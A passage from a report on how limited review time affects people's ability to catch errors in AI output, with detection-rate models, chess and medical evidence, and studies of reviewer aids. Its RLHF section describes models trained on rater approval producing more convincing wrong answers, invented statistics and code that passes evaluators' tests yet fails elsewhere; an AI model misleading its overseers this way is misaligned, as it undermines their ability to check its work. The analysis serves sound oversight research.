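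Doctors who use such tools report a similar imbalance. In the chart-review study behind the heart-valve example, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records, and they reported missing information more often than invented information. They could report only the omissions they noticed, so the real imbalance may be larger.

Invented details are rarer but can be just as hard to spot without the source. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* lists errors that reviewers found by comparing AI summaries with doctors' original notes. The AI invented follow-up arrangements 11 times, including appointments with specialists whom the notes never mentioned, and gave the wrong result for a physical examination twice. Follow-up appointments are an ordinary part of such a summary, so an invented one doesn't look suspicious.

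Unnecessary text can make all of these errors harder to find. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that AI-drafted replies to patients contain mistakes and extraneous details that doctors have to edit. When review time is fixed, each irrelevant sentence leaves less time to check the ones that matter.

### Training on what raters miss

The errors in AI output also depend on how developers trained the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Developers train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. A wrong answer that raters accept can be rated as highly as a right one, so training doesn't discourage the errors that raters miss.

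In an invented example, a model makes 50 easy errors and 50 subtle ones in a batch of work. Raters catch 90% of the easy errors and 30% of the subtle ones, and training removes each kind in those proportions.

| | Easy errors | Subtle errors | Caught by the same raters | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 |
| After training | 5 | 35 | 15 of 40 (38%) | 25 |

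The raters' detection rate falls from 60% to 38% even though their skill hasn't changed. Training has still helped, because fewer errors get through. Hurried raters would weaken that benefit. If they caught only 10% of the subtle errors, training would leave 45 of them instead of 35.

Wen and colleagues' experiment had a worse outcome than this example. They trained small models, long since surpassed, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators accepted wrong outputs about 18 to 24 percentage points more often.

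Before training, wrong arguments often contradicted themselves, and wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator tried. After training, the wrong arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. The wrong programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators looked for. Some passed every test the evaluators wrote but still failed on other inputs.

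Evaluators did not have time to read the full passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words. At 240 words a minute, they could read less than a fifth of that in the three minutes allowed, so they had to rely partly on the evidence the model presented. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

But the models weren't trained on these evaluators' judgements. One question-answering model was trained on judgements by people with no time limit, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, where people may spend only a minute or so on each vote. Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model for passing two very simple tests, meant to imitate how people check code. Training made both question-answering models' wrong answers more convincing by about the same amount, so the effect doesn't depend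 on hurried judgements. Any training that rewards some wrong answers can produce it. When the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

The experiment also didn't vary how much time the evaluators had. With an hour per passage, they might have caught many of the errors that training had made more convincing. The effect may be much larger or smaller in today's far more capable models, but the incentive to make errors convincing remains wherever developers reward approval from people who can't check everything.

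### Measured under time pressure or inferred?

Only the chess results compare shallow and deep mistakes at different speeds, though the fast and slow games had different positions. The patent study offers some support from professional work. When examiners' time fell by about half, they cut back most on obviousness rejections, which often require combining several documents.

The evidence for the rest of the ranking comes from people or machines that weren't rushed. Shafto's readers had ample time, so we can only infer that the gap between spelling errors and meaning errors holds under a tight limit. We also infer that hurried readers miss contradictions from how little they look back. The inference is safer for errors that require a lookup, because a reviewer with 20 seconds can't complete a check that takes 30.

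When reviewers see only the AI's text, extra time may help them least in catching omissions, because people can miss these however long they read. If so, cutting a review from ten minutes to two would mostly let through errors that the reviewer would have caught by comparing passages, opening a source or working through an argument.

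## How can a detection rate be estimated from a time budget?

A manager who plans a review decides how many items each reviewer gets, and that decision largely sets the time budget. Naito starts from a condition that the workload has to meet if reviewers are to check everything properly:

V × L ≤ C

The coverage ratio is C/(V × L), where C is the total reviewer time available in a period, V is the number of items that arrive in that period, and L is the reviewer time needed to check one item properly. Suppose 60 reports arrive each day, each needs 10 minutes, and the reviewers have 6 hours between them. Checking every report properly would take 600 minutes, but the reviewers have 360, so the coverage ratio is 0.6. They can check 36 reports properly and skip the other 24, or spend 6 minutes on each of the 60.

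If each of V items has a chance p of containing an error and the detection rate is d, reviewers on average catch Vpd errors and miss Vp(1 − d). A workplace usually sees only the errors its reviewers catch, and that number can stay the same while review gets much worse. In a batch of 100 items with 10 errors, reviewers who catch 80% find 8 errors and miss 2. If the batch doubles to 200 items with 20 errors and the detection rate falls to 40%, they still find 8 errors but miss 12.

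Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis and gives no formula for how fast the detection rate falls as the time per item shrinks. Two methods give rough estimates. One applies the effect of time in chess to review, and the other uses a separate curve of detection rate against time for each kind of error. Both estimates are original to this report, and neither uses measurements of people reviewing AI output.

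### Borrowing the effect of time from chess

The simplest assumption is that every halving of the time budget raises the share of missed errors by the same proportion. If reviewers miss a share m₀ of errors with a time budget of t₀, then with a budget of t they miss

m(t) = m₀ × (t₀/t)^k.

If k is 0, time makes no difference, and if k is 1, halving the time doubles the misses. The error rates at any two speeds give a value for k, which is the logarithm of the ratio of error rates (fast to slow) divided by the logarithm of the ratio of times (slow to fast). The table uses the grandmasters' blunders that Gobet reports and the blunders of the network that Dziwniel and Lu trained to imitate human players.

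| Comparison | Blunder rate | Time per move | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters, slow and fast games | 0.50% → 0.69% | 180 s → 30 s | 0.17 |
| Network on time-trouble boards, comfortable and real clock | 9.0% → 11.4% | 4.5 s → 1.2 s | 0.18 |
| Network on a broader sample, full and nearly empty clock | 5.2% → 8.8% | 4.5 s → 1.2 s (assumed) | 0.40 |

The thinking times used for the network are the averages that people spent on comfortable and critical clocks. Applying them to the broader sample is a guess, because its blunder rates come from changing only the clock the network was given. If thinking time fell by more than these averages suggest, k would be lower.

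With k between 0.17 and 0.40, halving the time budget raises the number of missed errors by roughly 12% to 32%. Here is what that means for a reviewer who misses 20% of errors with ten minutes per item:

| Time budget | Missed if k = 0.17 | Missed if k = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20% | 20% |
| 5 minutes | 23% | 26% |
| 2 minutes | 26% | 38% |
| 1 minute | 30% | 50% |

These figures are based on four assumptions: missed errors vary with time as chess blunders do, a slope measured over seconds per move also holds over minutes per report, the mix of errors stays the same, and reviewers use all the time they have.

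The first assumption looks too generous, because two experiments on checking give higher values of k than chess does. When radiologists read scans at double speed, major misses rose from 10% to 27% of reports, which implies a k of about 1.4 (plausible range about 0.4 to 2.0). In the experiment with alien patients, the timer cut the average time from 76 to 41 seconds and raised overreliance from 41% to 59%, which implies a k of about 0.6 (plausible range about 0.3 to 0.9). Both estimates are uncertain, and each range only just overlaps with the chess values. With a k of 0.6, the reviewer who misses 20% of errors in ten minutes would miss about 80% in one minute.

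The formula also gives absurd answers for very short times. With a k of 0.17, the same reviewer would still catch 42% of errors in 1.2 seconds, the average time Cigna's doctors spent on a claim. With a k of 0.40, the reviewer would miss more than 100% of errors in less than about 11 seconds.

### A separate curve for each kind of error

The second method avoids those answers by using the shape of the laboratory speed-accuracy curve, with the detection rate in place of d′. For each kind of error,

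d(t) = λ(1 − e^(−(t − δ)/τ)) for t above δ, and d(t) = 0 before that.

As in the laboratory curve, δ is the minimum time and λ is the ceiling. For a document, the minimum time may include opening a source. The time constant, τ, replaces 1/β, so a larger τ means slower progress towards the ceiling.

The exponential part follows from assuming that a reviewer searches a document in no fixed order and has the same small chance of finding the error each second. Out of 100 such reviewers, fewer find it in each later second because fewer are still looking. If a reviewer instead checks every claim exactly once, as in the earlier example of 20 claims, the curve is a straight line.

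Real searches for visible targets often come close to the exponential shape. *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019) reviews experiments in which trained soldiers looked for military targets in images, and describes the results with the same formula, including a ceiling and a short delay for pointing at the target. Even with unlimited time, soldiers often failed to find the target. They also searched at very different rates. In one experiment with 42 observers, the best searched at a rate 75% to 85% higher than the average. When people differ like this, the group average is a mixture of fast and slow curves, so it rises quickly at first and then keeps rising slowly for a long time.

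The same kind of curve describes airport screeners. Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger, in *Two-component model of security inspection*, analysed 416 screeners who each judged 40 X-ray images of bags, half of them containing a bomb. They fitted a curve to each screener's answers, and on average it explained about 80% of the variation. This is weaker support than it may seem, because the curves were cumulative and many formulas fit a curve that can only rise. The screeners also chose when to answer. Still, the result suggests that false alarms build up over time much as correct detections do, so a longer review can also produce more wrong rejections.

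There is less evidence for documents. In *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999) analysed 340 reviews of specifications, designs and code at a Lucent site in Nuremberg. Teams that spent more time preparing found more defects, with diminishing returns, which fits either method. Laitenberger and colleagues used a power formula like the one in the first method, but for defects found rather than missed, and they published standardised coefficients, which can't be converted into k. Teams also chose how long to prepare, and may have spent longer on documents that seemed to have more defects.

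### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a set of reports contains 100 errors. Sixty are surface errors, which a reviewer can see by reading the line, 30 are factual errors that need a lookup, and 10 are errors of reasoning.

| Kind of error | Number | Ceiling (λ) | Minimum time (δ) | Time constant (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 60 | 0.95 | 5 s | 20 s |
| Factual | 30 | 0.90 | 30 s | 120 s |
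| Reasoning | 10 | 0.70 | 60 s | 600 s |

For factual errors and a time budget of five minutes, (t − δ)/τ is 270/120, or 2.25. The detection rate is therefore 0.9 × (1 − e^(−2.25)), which is about 81%, so about 6 of the 30 factual errors escape. The same calculation for every kind of error gives these numbers of escaped errors:

| Time per report | Surface | Factual | Reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
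| 30 seconds | 19 | 30 | 10 | 59 |
| 1 minute | 7 | 24 | 10 | 41 |
| 2 minutes | 3 | 16 | 9 | 28 |
| 5 minutes | 3 | 6 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 minutes | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 20 minutes | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

Extending a review from 30 seconds to one minute mostly helps reviewers catch surface errors, and extending it from one minute to five mostly helps them catch factual errors. After ten minutes, almost all the improvement is in catching reasoning errors, which make up a tenth of the errors in the reports but nearly half of those missed in a five-minute review. Reviewers miss nine errors however long they take, because of the ceilings on detection rates.

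The results depend heavily on the invented numbers, which some evidence suggests are optimistic. In the example, a reviewer who finds a factual error takes two and a half minutes on average. In a study of *U-Lens*, an experimental tool for checking long AI answers, people without the tool took about 3.5 minutes for each check, and 1.75 of their five checks went to statements with nothing wrong (*U-Lens*, 2026). They therefore spent about 5.4 minutes checking for every real error they reached. A time constant of 300 seconds for factual errors would match this better.

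The ceilings may be too high as well. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On average, the reviewers reported three errors or fewer out of nine. They probably weren't short of time, because *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* puts the average review in a *BMJ* training trial at nearly two hours. Some reviewers may have stopped listing errors once they had enough to reject the paper, so a third could be too low a figure for what they could have caught. Still, a ceiling of one-third for factual and reasoning errors changes the estimate a great deal:

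| Assumptions | Escaped after 1 minute | After 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 41 | 17 | 10 |
| Slower fact checks (τ = 300 s) | 44 | 25 | 11 |
| Ceiling of one-third for factual and reasoning errors | 44 | 33 | 30 |

In all three versions, a one-minute review lets through more than 40 errors, but the benefit of a longer review differs. Going from five minutes to twenty catches 14 more errors if fact checks are slow, but only three more if the ceilings are low. With low ceilings, the reviewers need better sources or more expertise instead of more time.

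### Where the two methods disagree

The two formulas can give similar totals for the number of errors. In the worked example, a k of 0.53 reproduces the totals to within about one error at every time budget from 30 seconds to ten minutes. This is possible because a sum of several exponential curves with very different time constants can approximate a power law over a limited range. Totals that fit a simple power law can therefore come from several different processes. The example's numbers are invented, so the fit isn't evidence that k is really 0.53.

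The values of k from chess are lower than that. In the example, a ten-minute review misses 12 errors. With the chess values, the predicted number missed in a one-minute review is 18 to 30, compared with 41 under the second method.

The gap is much wider for subtle errors. In the example, reviewers miss 11% of factual errors in ten minutes. Based on the chess values, they would miss 18% to 36% in 30 seconds. Under the second method, they would miss all of them, because they need 30 seconds just to open the source.

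The first method has no minimum time. That may be reasonable for chess, where a player learns something from even a one-second look at the board, but not for errors that a reviewer can catch only by looking something up.

Some published models of AI review have the same weakness. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses an exponential curve that starts at zero, and shows that dividing the same effort equally between several rounds of checking doesn't change the chance of catching an error. Ten one-minute checks would be as good as one ten-minute check. But if errors of reasoning have a minimum time of one minute and the reviewer has to start afresh each time, ten one-minute checks would catch none of them, while a single ten-minute check would catch 42%.

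The first method is therefore best kept for small changes in time, such as a cut from ten minutes to seven, at a workplace that already knows its miss rate. Even then, the range of k should include 0.6, since the chess values are probably too low. For large cuts, or for errors that need a lookup, the second method is safer even with guessed numbers, because it requires the user to ask whether reviewers can do the check at all in the time available.

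### A test on AI reviewers

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested the shape of the curve with AI reviewers. Each reviewer, a Claude Sonnet 5.5 model, received a one-page brief with nine financial figures covering three companies. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period or another company. The reviewer could look up lines in the companies' accounts one at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check every figure. Lijo set the number of lookups at several levels and used 25 briefs with errors at each one.

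| Lookups allowed | Errors caught | Fitted exponential curve | Straight line to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 32% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 48% | 62% | 33% |
| 9 | 100% | 95% | 100% |

The first lookup raised the detection rate the most, as the exponential curve predicts. By Lijo's measure, that curve fit slightly better than a straight line. With 25 briefs per level, the true rate for three lookups could plausibly be from 30% to 67%, so the difference between 48% and 62% could easily be due to chance.

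The power law fits worse. Going from one lookup to three cut the misses from 68% to 52%, which implies a k of 0.24, well within the range from chess. With that k, the reviewers would still have missed 40% of errors with nine lookups, but they missed none. A power law never reaches zero, so it can't describe a search that eventually covers everything.

The curve rose early partly because reviewers chose well where to look. Their first lookup exposed the error in 32% of briefs, about twice as often as a random one would have. Some errors were also easier to notice. A figure copied from another company appeared twice in the brief, which gave reviewers a clue, and those with at least one lookup caught 89% of these errors, compared with 44% to 67% of the other kinds. This difference supports using a separate curve for each kind of error, although correcting any of them required a lookup.

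The experiment can't test the rest of the second method. A lookup either happened or didn't, so there was no minimum time to measure. Nine lookups covered everything, so there was no ceiling below 100%. The zero in the first row is also partly due to Lijo counting an error as caught only if the reviewer replaced it with the true figure, which a reviewer with no lookups had little chance of knowing.

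More importantly, these reviewers weren't people. Their lookups were limited, but their time wasn't, and they didn't read faster, get tired or watch a clock. The results are evidence about how a search with limited checks works, but they provide little evidence about how people behave in a hurry.

Another part of the experiment shows why a time budget gives only an upper limit on how much reviewers check. Lijo let the reviewers choose how many lookups to make and told some of them that 3% of briefs contained an error, when the true rate was 30%. Compared with reviewers who knew the true rate, they made about seven fewer lookups on average and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. Reviewers corrected the error every time they looked up a line that exposed it. People who trust the AI too much may likewise stop well before their time runs out, in which case a detection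 rate estimated from the full time budget would be too high.

Lijo also uses the curve in reverse, to work out how long a check should take. Another minute is worthwhile only if it is expected to save more than a minute of later work. Let κ be the average time needed to find an error that is present, q the share of drafts with an error, R the time needed to fix an error during review, and c the time it costs if it escapes. If the curve is exponential, with no minimum time and no ceiling below 100%, the best checking time is

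κ × ln(q(c − R)/κ),

or zero if the result is negative. Suppose κ is 5 minutes, a fix takes 10 minutes and an escaped error costs 10 hours. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the best check takes about 12 minutes. If only 1% do, it takes about 50 seconds. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts still contain an error after review. A better AI therefore makes the reviewer's work shorter but doesn't make the final output more accurate, until the AI is so good that checking no longer pays.

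This advice would change if reviewers needed some minimum time before they could catch anything. If that minimum were a minute, a 50-second check would catch nothing, and the choice would be between no check and a much longer one.

### How to measure the curve on people

An experiment could replace the guesses in both methods with measurements. Researchers would plant known errors in AI output, randomly assign reviewers different time limits, and record which errors the reviewers catch and which correct items they reject. The researchers could then fit a ceiling, a minimum time and a time constant for each kind of error.

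Random assignment of time budgets matters because curves of detection rate against time are misleading when people choose their own time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short programs with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the supplied tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This difference isn't strong evidence that longer review works better, because fixing a defect also takes time, and careful people may both work longer and catch more. The share of defects fixed also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

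Their results suggest recording what reviewers do as well as how long they take. In 29 of the 71 cases, participants ran only the required tests or made general checks, such as running the supplied example again. Spending more time on those checks would probably not have revealed the defect. If reviewers' detection rate levels off at a low value because they make the wrong checks, they need a different remedy from reviewers who run out of time.

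The planted errors have to resemble real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a set of research papers into which a language model had inserted contradictions. People who rated 50 of the contradictions found that 34% didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. A reviewer might notice the awkward join and catch the error without checking the claim, which would inflate the measured detection rate. Litvak notes that in the test of AI reviewers on psychology papers, nobody knows how closely the mix of planted errors matches the mix in real papers.

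*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a procedure that would help prepare the items. Someone works out the correct answer independently, keeps a verified copy, and then makes one known change to the answer. Reviewers receive either neutral instructions or an explicit request to look for errors. This comparison matters because participants in an error-finding experiment are likely to be more suspicious than people at work.

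The length of an AI output should be controlled separately from the time allowed to review it. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) had people judge whether AI answers of different lengths were correct, but longer answers also took longer to read, so the effects of length and reading time couldn't be separated. The paper recommends that future studies limit or record reading time. A calibration experiment could set the same time limits for reviewing short and long reports, to test whether doubling the length doubles the minimum time, the time constant or both.

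Researchers could save effort by recording when each reviewer finds each error in one long session, instead of running many sessions with different time limits. Drury and Forsman (1996), in *Measurement of the speed accuracy operating characteristic for visual search*, compared the two methods with twelve practised people in a computer-generated search task and found only one significant difference in fifteen comparisons. But people who know they have one minute may read a report in a different order from people who have twenty, so the single-session method would have to be tested on documents first.

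Each reviewer should also keep the same time limit throughout, or have a long break before changing it. In the first version of the alien experiment, people seem to have kept hurrying after the timer was removed.

The experiment would have to be large. To measure a detection rate of around 50% to within 10 percentage points, researchers need about 100 planted errors. Three kinds of error at five time limits would take 1,500. With limits of 30 seconds, 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes, the reviewing time depends mainly on how rare the errors are:

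| Share of items with an error | Items to review | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 3,000 | 185 hours |
| 1 in 10 | 15,000 | 925 hours |
| 1 in 50 | 75,000 | 4,625 hours |

Testing with frequent errors requires the least reviewing but is also the least realistic, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. A reasonable compromise would be to measure detection at all five time limits with frequent errors, then repeat one or two limits with rare errors to see how far detection falls. Fitting one curve to all five limits would reduce the number of errors needed, but results from the same reviewer tend to be similar, which would raise that number again.

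A workplace can make a rougher estimate of its detection rate from its own queue. Naito suggests regularly inserting known errors as an audit and capping the workload below the point where reviewers start to miss more of them. Even 100 planted errors would be enough to tell whether detection is closer to 80% or 40%. This can't be determined from the number of errors caught in ordinary work. Someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that reviewers miss before the output is released.

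## What helps when reviewers cannot have more time?

A team that can't add reviewing hours can still choose which items get the most time, give reviewers tools, prepare them beforehand or have two people check the same item. Researchers have studied all of these, but mostly with people who worked at their own pace.

### Where chess players spend their time

*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) examined whether chess players spend their limited time where it helps most, using 12.49 million Lichess games from 2019. For each position, the researchers compared the move an engine chooses when it searches to depth 1 (one half-move ahead) with the move it chooses at depth 15. They measured the benefit of thinking as the difference in winning chances between the two moves, as scored by the deeper search.

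In one example, the shallow search favours taking a pawn with the queen. The deeper search shows that the capture lets White start a winning attack with a rook sacrifice, and that offering to trade queens prevents the attack, so the benefit of thinking longer is large. In another example, both searches favour the same capture, so the benefit is zero.

In all 11 time controls, players thought longer on moves where thinking had a larger benefit. As that benefit rose from 0 to 40 percentage points in the chance of winning, the average move took about 0.67 seconds longer in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds longer in ten-minute games. Stronger players matched their time to the benefit more closely, though Russek and colleagues call the difference modest. At every skill level, time and benefit were only weakly correlated within a game, at roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

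Players can't know how much thinking will help before they have thought. Their thinking times matched an estimate of the expected benefit better than the actual benefit. The expected benefit is high when several moves look about equally good at first and a deeper search could change their order. Players slowed down in such positions even when the move that looked best at first was best. Similarly, a reviewer who looks up a doubtful figure and finds it correct hasn't necessarily wasted time.

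These players were under real time pressure, especially in the one-minute games. But nobody assigned them different ways of dividing their time, so the study can't show how many errors they would avoid by dividing it better.

### Why equal time can be wasteful

Suppose a reviewer has four minutes for two items. One may contain a surface error, and the other may contain a factual error that needs a lookup. With the invented detection curves from the earlier worked example, the reviewer would catch these shares of the errors:

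| Time on each item | Surface errors caught | Factual errors caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes and 2 minutes | 95% | 47% | 71% |
| 1 minute and 3 minutes | 89% | 64% | 77% |

Moving a minute from the first item to the second lowers detection by 6 percentage points on the first and raises it by 17 on the second. Averaging the two detection rates treats both kinds of error as equally common and equally harmful. If surface errors were three times as common, moving the minute would do about as well as leaving it where it was.

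A reviewer with very little time can catch more errors by skipping an item. Suppose a reviewer has one minute for two items that both need a lookup. If they spend thirty seconds on each, they catch no factual errors, because opening the source takes that long. If they spend the full minute on one item, they catch 20% of its factual errors, or 10% across both.

For surface errors, however, splitting the time evenly works better. Thirty seconds on each of two items catches 68% of them, while a minute on one item and none on the other catches only 44% overall. Skipping therefore makes sense only when the errors that matter take a long time to check. The team should also label skipped items as unreviewed, or readers may assume someone has checked them.

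### Can reviewers tell which items deserve the time?

AI output gives few visible clues about which claims are doubtful, but the AI's own stated confidence is one possible guide. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using tasks such as spotting deceptive messages and unsafe plans. When one right and one wrong answer from Claude Sonnet 4.6 were picked at random, the model had stated lower confidence in the wrong one about 73% of the time. The figure for Gemini 3 Flash was 68%, and guessing would give 50%.

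A model's confidence could still help a reviewer decide what to check first. If errors are rare and confidence follows a bell curve for both right and wrong answers, checking the least confident half of Sonnet's answers would cover about 80% of its errors, compared with 50% for a random half. But the 73% comes from a mixture of tasks, and a model may be less confident on the harder ones. Confidence would probably be less useful in a queue of similar items.

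Checking only low-confidence answers also misses errors that the model makes consistently. Shi and colleagues collected five answers from Sonnet to each question. In 39 cases where a household robot should have refused an unsafe task, all five answers accepted it, although the human raters had refused.

Shi and colleagues also used confidence to choose between the human's answer and the AI's on each item. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 percentage points worse on average than always using whichever source was more accurate overall. Always choosing correctly between the two would have gained more than ten points. They report no time limit, so whether confidence scores help hurried reviewers remains untested.

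### Help from another AI answer

Shi and colleagues also tested whether AI assistance improved people's own judgements. They used 3,957 questions and 416 raters, and took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer. One method showed raters up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about.

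| Method | Overall accuracy, without and with help | Accuracy where the model was wrong, without and with help |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

People corrected about 40% fewer of the model's errors, but overall accuracy barely changed because they did better where the model was right, by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 with Gemini's.

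Results differed widely by task. These are the accuracy figures for the 3,163 questions set aside for testing:

| Task | No help | Possible answers | Smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness questions | 38% | 69% | 72% |
| Spotting sabotage by an AI agent | 61% | 66% | 72% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 40% | 42% | 48% |
| Cultural knowledge | 71% | 72% | 73% |
| Picking the reply a user preferred | 46% | 50% | 45% |
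| Deciding whether a robot should refuse a task | 85% | 83% | 84% |
| Spotting deceptive messages | 47% | 42% | 48% |
| Factual questions | 80% | 53% | 77% |

In the robot task, people missed 10.3% of detailed unsafe plans without help, 18.8% when given possible answers and 15.1% when given smaller questions. With help, they judged safe plans more accurately, which offset much of the loss in accuracy on unsafe ones.

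Listing alternatives did little to help people notice a wrong answer. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters choosing from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time for deceptive messages and 16% for preferred replies. The smaller questions often left people little to work out. On the cultural questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers.

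Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't establish that the help caused the changes. They collected data for the conditions in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. Still, the assisted raters did worse where the model was wrong and better where it was right, which suggests they were following the AI. A less able group would probably have done worse on all questions.

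The drop on factual questions may have another cause. The assistants couldn't search the web, but the models whose errors Shi and colleagues counted could on these questions, so raters may have seen worse advice than the model's separate answers suggest.

None of this was tested under time pressure. Shi and colleagues recorded how long people took and found that large increases in time didn't reliably come with better accuracy. They suggest showing people evidence without the AI's verdict, which helped people better judge when to rely on the AI in earlier research on fact-checking. A hurried reviewer might benefit from having the right source already open, but that also needs testing.

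### Flags that point to possible errors

An AI can also point to a specific place where something may be wrong, which saves the reviewer from searching. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated this for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. From October 2027, states that pay the wrong amount too often will have to cover part of the cost of benefits. To avoid this, a state can have experienced staff recheck cases before it pays.

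The simulation used government records of real payment errors but no real AI system. Chohlas-Wood assumed that AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a case file and that 80% of its flags would be real errors. The other main assumptions were:

| | Ordinary check of one part of a case | Check of one AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Chance of correcting an error that is there | 50% | 80% |

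With these numbers, a reviewer spends about eight minutes checking flags for each error corrected. If one in ten parts of a case contained an error, ordinary checks would take 200 minutes per correction. A statistical risk model can reduce that time by choosing cases more likely to contain errors, but the reviewer still has to find the errors in each case.

Chohlas-Wood compared flags alone, risk scores alone and a combination of the two. Among the 27 states and districts that started at or above the 6% error threshold, the combination brought 26 below it, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for flags alone. Where both the combination and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combination. That ratio fell to 2.8 when ordinary checks corrected 80% of errors instead of 50%.

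Flags alone did worst because they can't reveal income that an applicant never reported. Even if AI flagged every error visible in the files, flags alone would bring only 21 of the 27 below the threshold. The combination also left a gap because reviewers checked only the flags in flagged cases. A reviewer of AI output who checks only the flagged sentences would miss most omissions.

The simulation doesn't model time pressure. In it, a check done in half the time is just as likely to correct an error. In practice, a hurried reviewer might dismiss real flags or assume that an unflagged passage is correct. The simulated savings are a reason to run a trial with real reviewers, but they aren't evidence that flags would keep reviewers catching as many errors under a tight time limit.

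### Making people engage before the AI writes

Reviewers can also learn the subject before they check anything. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested a way to encourage this with 398 participants. Each participant wrote an essay about the four-day working week from four source summaries. They then judged, without AI help, eight AI-written passages about the same sources, half of which were flawed.

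Some participants wrote the essay without AI, and others had an ordinary chatbot throughout. A third group had a chatbot that offered guidance but didn't write any text until their draft contained a position and an argument for it. This forced them to engage with the subject first, but it also made them wait, and the wait alone might have changed how they worked.

A fourth group controlled for time. Each person in it was paired with someone from the third group, and their chatbot was due to start writing text after the same number of minutes as their partner's, however much they had written themselves. Of the 60 who gained this function before finishing, 38 hadn't yet met the third group's requirement, and 16 of those had written nothing. Comparing the two groups therefore helps separate the effect of engaging from the effect of waiting.

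| | Ordinary chatbot | Time-matched wait | Required engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws detected | 49% | 53% | 49% |
| Detected flaws correctly classified | 78.1% | 83.6% | 90.4% |
| All flaws detected and correctly classified | 38.3% | 44.7% | 44.2% |
| Time spent judging passages | 22.2 minutes | 20.3 minutes | 17.4 minutes |

Required engagement didn't help people detect more flaws. When they did detect a flaw, they were better at telling whether the passage misreported the evidence or drew an unsupported conclusion from it. This advantage was clear compared with the ordinary chatbot but only borderline compared with the time-matched wait. When missed flaws were included, the differences in correct diagnosis could have been due to chance.

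Su and colleagues also recruited the control group after the others, so the comparison wasn't fully randomised. A software fault kept 14 of the control group's 94 members from getting the text-writing function when they should have.

Participants set their own pace, so the trial didn't test time pressure. The engagement group detected as many flaws as the ordinary chatbot group in about a fifth less time, which would help in a rushed review. But they had spent almost five minutes longer on the essay, so their total time was about the same. It is also uncertain whether engagement explains the faster review, because people who wrote without any AI also had to engage with the subject, yet took 21 minutes to judge the passages.

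This approach makes most sense when the same person prepares the material and later checks it, and has more time at the start than at the end. Someone who receives a finished report on an unfamiliar subject has had no earlier chance to engage with the material.

### When does a second reviewer help?

If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If they miss exactly the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing and 40% still escape. In general,

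chance that both miss an error = m₁ × m₂ + c,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two reviewers' miss rates. The term c is zero if their misses are unrelated and positive if they tend to miss the same errors.

When total time is fixed, adding a second reviewer also halves the time each person gets. The table uses the earlier invented curve for factual errors, which has a minimum time of 30 seconds and a ceiling of 90%. In the last column, the 10% of errors beyond the ceiling are the same for both reviewers.

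| Total time | One reviewer misses | Two miss, if misses are unrelated | Two miss, if they share a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 11% | 4% | 11% |
| 2 minutes | 53% | 64% | 65% |

Splitting ten minutes between two reviewers helps only if the second can catch errors the first would never find. Splitting two minutes makes detection worse even then, because each reviewer spends half of their one minute opening the source. A second reviewer can also increase false alarms. If each wrongly rejects 10% of correct items and their mistakes are unrelated, 19% of correct items would be rejected by at least one of them.

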